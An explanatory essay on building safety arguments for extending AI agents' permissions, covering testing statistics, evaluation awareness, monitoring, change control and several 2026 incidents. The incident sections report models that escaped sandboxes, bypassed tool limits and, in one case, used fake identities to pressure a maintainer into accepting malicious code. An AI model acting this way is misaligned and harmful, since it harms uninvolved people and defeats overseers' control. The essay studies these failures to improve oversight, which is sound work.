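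Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines the held-out attacks with the ones Apollo had shared, so it probably makes the new version look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

A held-out set becomes less useful as it is reused. If the developer learns which cases failed and changes the agent accordingly, the set becomes part of the tuning. Even if the developer learns only whether the agent passed, repeated attempts make an eventual pass weaker evidence. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and its developer keeps making changes that don't affect this rate, testing each version on 300 fresh scenarios. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about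 40%. A safety argument that reports a perfect score should therefore also report the failed attempts that preceded it.

### What scenario tests are good for

Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, distinguish between testing to find and remove faults and testing to estimate how reliable a program is. Most of the problems above concern the second purpose. A test meant to find faults doesn't have to be representative, and deliberately difficult scenarios are better because they expose more faults. The 81% miss rate is a poor estimate of how auto mode performs in an average office, but Anthropic can use it to decide where to look for improvements.

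Scenarios can also catch regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. The developer keeps every scenario the agent has failed and reruns them all after each change. Tuning the agent to these scenarios does no harm here, because the purpose is to confirm that it still handles them. For a developer who extends an agent in steps, this is probably the most efficient use of old tests. If the office assistant starts revealing medical appointments after it gains access to the shared drive, rerunning the first scenario should expose the problem within minutes.

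A passed set can also support a claim about reliability, if the claim is modest. Strigini (2025) argued at a workshop that setting out the probabilities formally can show that a claim is outlandish, while a similar but more modest claim may be provable with some added evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculate, for example, that a developer needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers, but only about four million miles without an injury to show the same for injuries.

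For the office assistant, such a claim might read: "We drew 300 requests at random from those that employees made in September. The employee approved each draft, and the model version did not change. No message went to the wrong person. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such requests lead to a message going to the wrong person." A reviewer can check every part of this claim, provided the model didn't recognise the tests and behave differently. The claim doesn't extend to requests made after the company lets the assistant act unattended, because both the system and the requests will then be different.

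Unlike carmakers, agent developers can run tests in parallel at little cost. The 15,000 runs needed to show fewer than one bad message a year might take an afternoon. Finding 15,000 realistic requests is harder, and judging the results is harder still. Even for conventional software, NIST calls determining the correct output for each test the most glaring problem of all.

A company is unlikely to have people read 15,000 messages closely, so another model will probably grade them, and any failures it misses weaken the bound. If the grader detects only a share s of the failures, the bound after n apparent passes is 3/(s × n). With a grader that detects half of the failures, 15,000 apparent passes give the same bound as 7,500 passes with a grader that detects them all. The company can estimate s by having people plant known failures among the messages, but it would then have to show that the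 planted failures are as hard to detect as real ones.

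## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

The company could test its office assistant on every kind of request that employees will make and still be wrong about how it will behave at work. The assistant might recognise a test and act differently because of it, or the test conditions might differ from those of use. For example, a tester might stop each run after ten minutes, although the assistant will work all night once the company lets it act unattended.

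### Why a braking system cannot recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An emergency braking system lacks this awareness. It reacts to a few measurements, such as the car's speed and the distance to the object ahead, and the same measurements produce the same reaction on a test track and on a road. The track may be unrealistic, but the system can't detect that it is being tested. A carmaker would have to add that ability deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines whose software detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them.

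A capable language model can recognise a test without being specially programmed to. It has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it about AI tests, and anything in its context can serve as a clue. For example, an inbox with only three e-mails, all from people with bland names, looks like a test. Developers can't easily remove this ability, because an assistant that can spot a fake invoice can probably also spot a fake inbox.

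Evaluation awareness weakens the statistical bounds that a developer can draw from passed tests. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at its normal rate in the rest. Only the unrecognised tests are informative, so after n passes the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/((1 − a) × n), and the developer usually doesn't know a. With 300 passes, the bound is 1% if the model recognises none of the tests and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

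Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in use, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. A developer who sees bad behaviour in a test therefore needs to know what the model would do if it thought the situation was real before dismissing the behaviour or assuming it would also occur in use.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

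The simplest measurement counts how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did this about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributes the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and to how the model words them. The count can also be too low, since models don't write down everything that influences them. For one series of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs where the model never mentioned a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to establish how the model would behave outside a test.

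*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how reliably a model distinguishes current safety tests from real use. It includes transcripts of both, because a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score on tests alone. It also measures how easy a particular test is to recognise, so a developer could check its own scenarios before relying on them in a safety argument.

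It is difficult to disguise a test from a capable agent. *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the UK AI Security Institute, reports an experiment from April 2026 with an open-source agent in a sandbox. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report. Its earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 discusses the topic under the claim that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its alignment. That claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, so it will be harder to defend for better models. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated AI research as low, but less confidently than before because models have saturated its best task-based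 tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models solve nearly all of a test, the test can't show how much more the next model can do.

The company with the office assistant can avoid part of the problem by testing on real work. It could give the assistant an employee's actual files and requests, let it write messages, and block each one when the assistant tries to send it. Until the first message is blocked, the model has the same information as in normal use, so nothing indicates that this is a test. This works less well for long tasks, because someone has to make up replies to the blocked messages.

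### Right once and right every time

A model may also behave differently from one run to the next even when it does not detect that it is being tested. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this inconsistency with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on every try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%.

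The best models got only 2% to 4% of the questions wrong on a single try, but when the questions were repeated, they gave at least one wrong answer on about 14% of them. The errors are therefore spread over many more questions than a model fails on one try. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would make no difference. A developer who ran each question once would have counted most of the unreliable ones as passed.

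Employees make the same kinds of request repeatedly. If the assistant handles a routine request correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of getting 20 in a row right.

The exam measures ability and provides little direct evidence about safety. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is mainly a concern for agents that work from screenshots. Still, a safety argument would be stronger if the developer ran each scenario many times, with small changes in wording, and counted it as passed only if every run succeeded.

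### Internet access in a cyber test

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test acted against people who were not involved in it. Seven models had to find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks, and the institute ran the exercise 122 times.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, according to its *Incident Report*. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

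In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

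The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, so detection took up to three days. The institute then stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have blocked the first action.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That rate is hard to apply elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although the institute saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left.

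### What the model said and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether the model attacked because it believed this:

1. They took the summary of past work that lets the model continue a long task, from just before it submitted the malicious code.
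2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies from the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

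Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers about what it would or should do as evidence of what it will do. If the company asked the office assistant whether a meeting notice should mention an illness, the assistant would almost certainly answer no, but that is weak evidence about what it will write after several hours of rearranging calendars.

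Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it disclosed three break-ins by its own models. It wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from one incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been while trying to finish the task.

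### Why newer models did better

Newer models behaved better in simulated versions of these incidents. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, the even newer Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why Opus 5.5 did better. Anthropic credits better training. It found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, on a held-out test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did better partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that its alignment might be under evaluation.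 Models that showed this awareness generally did not attack.

An improvement that comes from training should carry over to use, but one that comes from recognising tests may not. Both could explain part of an improvement. Anthropic's training experiment is good evidence that training helps, but a model might recognise its held-out evaluation as a test. Anthropic is cautious about its results for a different reason. Its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

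Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Recognising a simulation evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models say this in real use too. A model that acts recklessly in what it takes to be a simulation will be dangerous when it mistakes real use for one.

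### Sandboxes and web tools

OpenAI had given its agents less freedom than UK AISI did. In the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the agents worked in a sealed sandbox, which OpenAI assumed would contain them. Anthropic recounts that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Monitoring was switched off, so there was no second safeguard to catch the escape.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the first three of its four break-ins. A misunderstanding with a testing partner caused the configuration error behind those three, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and nobody had checked the connection. Detection took much longer than at UK AISI. Anthropic identified the earliest break-in, from January 2026, about seven months later in August, after a first search of roughly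 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a review of milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the break-ins.

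The page-fetching tool is the most instructive of these cases for a developer adding a single capability. Claude had permission to fetch pages within certain limits, and a safety argument for that permission would naturally have assumed that the limits worked. Such a mistaken assumption could go unnoticed for a long time. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended.

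### Two readings of the incidents

Critics see these as safety arguments whose assumptions failed. UK AISI relied on a judgement about older models, OpenAI on a sandbox, and Anthropic on a partner's configuration. In each case, people discovered the failure only after agents had acted against outsiders. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the UK AISI incident by warning that detecting such behaviour afterwards will not be enough. If organisations that specialise in AI safety can misjudge what internet access allows, an ordinary company could easily misjudge what its assistant will do with a mail account.

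Defenders reply that the serious incidents all happened in tests that invited attacks. The testers had removed the usual safeguards, some of the models were unreleased, and UK AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic also checked its commercial safeguards against its three main break-ins and found that the cyber filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two.

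This is a fair answer to the worry that an office assistant will soon carry out such attacks, but it has gaps. Anthropic's October review covers internal use as well as tests, and some of its partners have access to Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

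Defenders of per-capability arguments can also say that these organisations needed more written arguments. To justify internet access, UK AISI would have had to write something like "the agents will not use it against outsiders" and give evidence for it. A reviewer could then have noticed that the evidence came from weaker models. Of the three organisations, UK AISI would probably have gained the most from writing this down, since it knew what it had granted and only its judgement was out of date.

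Writing down the assumption that the environment was offline would have helped Anthropic less, because it looks unremarkable in a list and only testing the connection would have shown that it was false. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify this before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is false, a model that discovers it is online can conclude that the internet is part of the simulation.

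OpenAI would have gained the least, because inspecting the sandbox might not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about. It needed another barrier that would still work if the sandbox failed. Anthropic drew the same lesson from its own break-ins, where it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. UK AISI now requires test environments to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The office assistant's mail gateway meets that standard for messages to outside addresses, as long as the assistant has no other way to send them. The company has no such barrier for what the assistant writes to colleagues, so that part of its argument still depends on how well the tests predict the model's behaviour at work.

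## Whether an argument survives later changes, and who can refuse an extension

Each of these test results applies to one version of one model, and AI companies replace their models every few months. Auto mode worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 when Anthropic launched it as a preview in March 2026. The prompt injection tests Anthropic published in August used Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Evidence about an aircraft part can stay valid for years because the part stays the same. But an agent's model makes the decisions for every function, so a new model changes all of them at once. The company with the office assistant would have to recheck every argument that relied on the old model, even if it hadn't changed any permissions.

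### A new model in the office assistant

Suppose the assistant may read files, open known public web pages and send messages to colleagues with the employee's approval. The company now switches to a newer model and changes nothing else:

| Evidence or assumption | After the switch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the login system, mail gateway and file access | Carry over | This is ordinary software, which works the same way with any model. |
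| The four scenarios and the 300 sampled requests | Rerun | The results show what the old model wrote. |
| Prompt injection tests | Write new attacks and run them | Attackers will adapt their texts to the new model. |
| The list of dangerous combinations | Review | A more able model may find uses for its tools that the old one missed. |
| Assumption that the company tested the model in use | Lapses | It is false from the moment of the switch. |
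| Assumption that the employee reads each message | Check again | People may read less carefully if the new model makes fewer obvious mistakes. |

Barriers outside the model stay valid longest as things change, which is another reason to base as much of the argument as possible on them. The rest of the argument takes a lot of work to renew. If ten functions each rely on 300 passed tests, adding an eleventh takes 300 new tests, but replacing the model behind the original ten takes 3,000.

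The company could save some work by giving both models the same requests and having people read only the cases where the models disclosed different facts or disclosed them to different recipients. This would reveal new mistakes but not those that both models make.

Even rerunning every test may miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Such models can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Old tests mainly cover the failures of old models, so passing them again is weaker evidence than it was the first time.

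### Claims tied to monitored indicators

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to work out when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Cârlan and others proposed one answer that year, the dynamic safety case, in which the developer ties claims to indicators that it monitors while people use the system. For the office assistant, this could work as follows:

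1. The company chooses an indicator for each claim or assumption. For "the employee reads each message before approving it", it could measure the time between the draft appearing and the approval.
2. It sets a limit in advance. Nobody can read 100 words in three seconds, so a typical approval time that short would show that the assumption is false.
3. Software monitors the indicator. If it crosses the limit, the software flags the assumption and every claim that depends on it.
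4. A named person either finds new evidence for those claims or withdraws the permission.

The contracts from avionics would help with the third step, because they record which claims depend on which.

Most indicators change only after something has gone wrong. Suppose employees send 1,000 messages a day, and a new model raises the share that go to the wrong person from 0.2% to 1%, or from two a day to ten. If employees report one mistake in ten, the company will receive about seven reports in the first week instead of one or two, which is enough to notice, but by then about 70 messages will have gone to the wrong people. If the claim is that a harm should happen only once in ten years, the indicator would probably stay at zero for months even if the claim were false.

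The most useful indicator for an agent may be its model's version number, because it changes before any harm occurs. A new number would immediately flag every claim that relies on the model. But the company can monitor the number only if the model's developer announces each change, and Lee and colleagues warn that developers may update a model without notice.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers of AI-based devices often want to retrain their models, but a significant change normally requires a new application. A law of December 2022 provides for an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, describes the procedure:

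1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans to make.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that the changed device must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and authorises it only if it is satisfied about every change on the list.
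5. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. It documents the change and updates the labelling.
6. If a change is not on the list, or the device misses a required result, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally cannot legally sell the device, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction.

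The law also limits the drift through which a surgical robot's chain of equivalence claims came to include an operating table. A manufacturer claiming that a new device is equivalent to one that has changed under a plan must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

A plan for the office assistant might look like this:

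| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Replace the model with a newer version from the same developer. Tools, recipients and approvals stay the same. |
| Tests | 300 fresh requests for each function, every scenario that an earlier version failed, and new attacks that outside testers write against the new model. |
| Acceptance limits | No message goes to the wrong person, and no attack gets a file out. |
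| If a test fails | Keep the old model. |
| Outside the plan | New tools, new kinds of recipient, and sending without approval. |

Because the company sets the limits before it sees any results, it can't quietly relax them after a disappointing test. To have the option of staying on the old model, it would also need a contract with the model's developer that keeps that version available until testing is finished.

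Choosing which tests to put in the plan is harder. A device that reads X-rays does the same job after retraining, so its manufacturer can measure the same errors as before. But a new general-purpose model may fail in ways that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Such a plan therefore suits small updates better than a new generation of models, which probably needs a new argument.

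The FDA's plans also work because the agency can keep a device off the market. In an office, someone outside the team that wants the new model would need similar authority.

### Permissions that users grant themselves

Both remedies assume that someone proposes each extension and waits for an answer. But users of Claude Code have widened their agents' permissions themselves, by writing standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

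Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing Python is nearly the same as allowing everything, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything the user's account can do. In addition, a quarter of interactive sessions begin with approvals switched off.

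Each of these rules is an extension because it lifts a restriction, but nobody wrote a safety argument for it. If Anthropic had argued that the original product was safe because the user approved each command, that argument would have become partly false for about half of these users, even though Anthropic had changed nothing.

Auto mode reverses some of this growth. It ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so commands that the rule would have allowed still go to the classifier. But the rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

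Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it would produce poor work rather than because it is dangerous, but the contrast suggests that they pay more attention when a decision covers a whole task. The company could ask employees to approve the assistant's plan for the night instead of each action, though it would still have to check that the assistant kept to the plan.

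### From a coding agent to most Claude apps

Auto mode went from an optional preview to a default setting in most of Anthropic's apps in about seven months. In March, customers on one business plan could try it in Claude Code, and it was off by default in the desktop app. In August it became the default in Claude Code for most plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on two plans for individuals and one for teams.

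Anthropic used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but states that the published data is specific to Claude Code. Some of that data applies to the other products much better than the rest does.

The prompt injection tests probably carry over best, because they included browser tasks and the result depended mostly on the models, which resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. But the testers connected the agents to the browser with their own software, so the tests did not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension.

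Apollo's trial is more specific to programming. It used records of coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier information about code, such as whether a repository is public. To judge an e-mail, the classifier would need different information, such as who the recipient is and what they are allowed to know.

The comparison with human approval carries over least to other apps. The paid testers saw dangerous shell commands, and the production data came from Claude Code sessions. Programmers may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, which helps explain why they stop reading them. Someone who uses a chat app to manage a calendar may see only a few and read them carefully. People in Yan's experiment saw few prompts, and they caught a much larger share of the overreach than Anthropic's testers caught of the dangerous commands. So auto mode could be safer than manual approval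 in Claude Code but less safe than manual approval in another app.

Anthropic may also have tested the other apps, but its October notice gives no figures for them. The published evidence supports the August decision much better than the October one.

### Who can refuse an extension

Customers can refuse auto mode. An administrator can turn it off or set a different default for the whole organisation, and individual users can switch modes themselves. In March, users who did nothing kept manual approval, but in August most of those who had never chosen a mode were moved to auto mode. For the office assistant, the company could require that silence always counts as a refusal.

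However, customers can't refuse the development of a new model, a decision that belongs mainly to the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group can therefore recommend a refusal but can't impose one.

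OpenAI has nevertheless stopped its own work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause, its first in response to safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pause at that level. That commitment is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier model developers to have such a policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

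The autumn pause began with a small breach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, recounts what happened:

1. On 20 September an agent in training was working on a task that involved searching. It used a misconfigured address-lookup service to send questions to a chatbot outside the company.
2. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.
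3. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later.
4. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to detect a problem or decide to stop the model.

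The same OpenAI account divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

When an OpenAI model moves from research to staff use, it gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. The company then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring. In effect, reviewers grant several capabilities together in one review of the whole system. This makes it easier to consider how the capabilities combine, but a reviewer who objects only to the source code access needs a way to refuse only that.

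Outsiders can examine some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the access was much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

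The US federal government also reviews new models. When Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this process in August, it was voluntary and the government had not published its details. Some duties are legally binding. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with a Californian law on frontier AI and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Letting an office assistant send e-mail without approval would rarely raise any of these risks, so the company using the assistant would usually have to decide whether to allow it.

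### Commercial pressure and the reasons for moving in steps

Developers have a good reason to extend agents' permissions in steps. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it wants to learn from gradual deployment as well as from theory. Its experience with the long-running model supports this. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could still withdraw access easily at that point.

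But each step also adds customers who use the new function. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 of its employees. If a new model later worked badly with auto mode, Anthropic would disrupt these customers' work by withdrawing the mode. Refusing to make auto mode the default in August would have been much less disruptive.

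Safety measures also cost money while competitors keep releasing products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for its monitoring instead of charging customers, even as it prepares to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, considers OpenAI's effort genuine but thinks market pressure will partly determine how long it lasts.

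The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay despite that pressure. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, welcomed the August pause but argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than stop for a fixed period. A developer could apply the same principle to each extension by publishing, before any customer uses it, the required results and the results that would make the developer withdraw the function.
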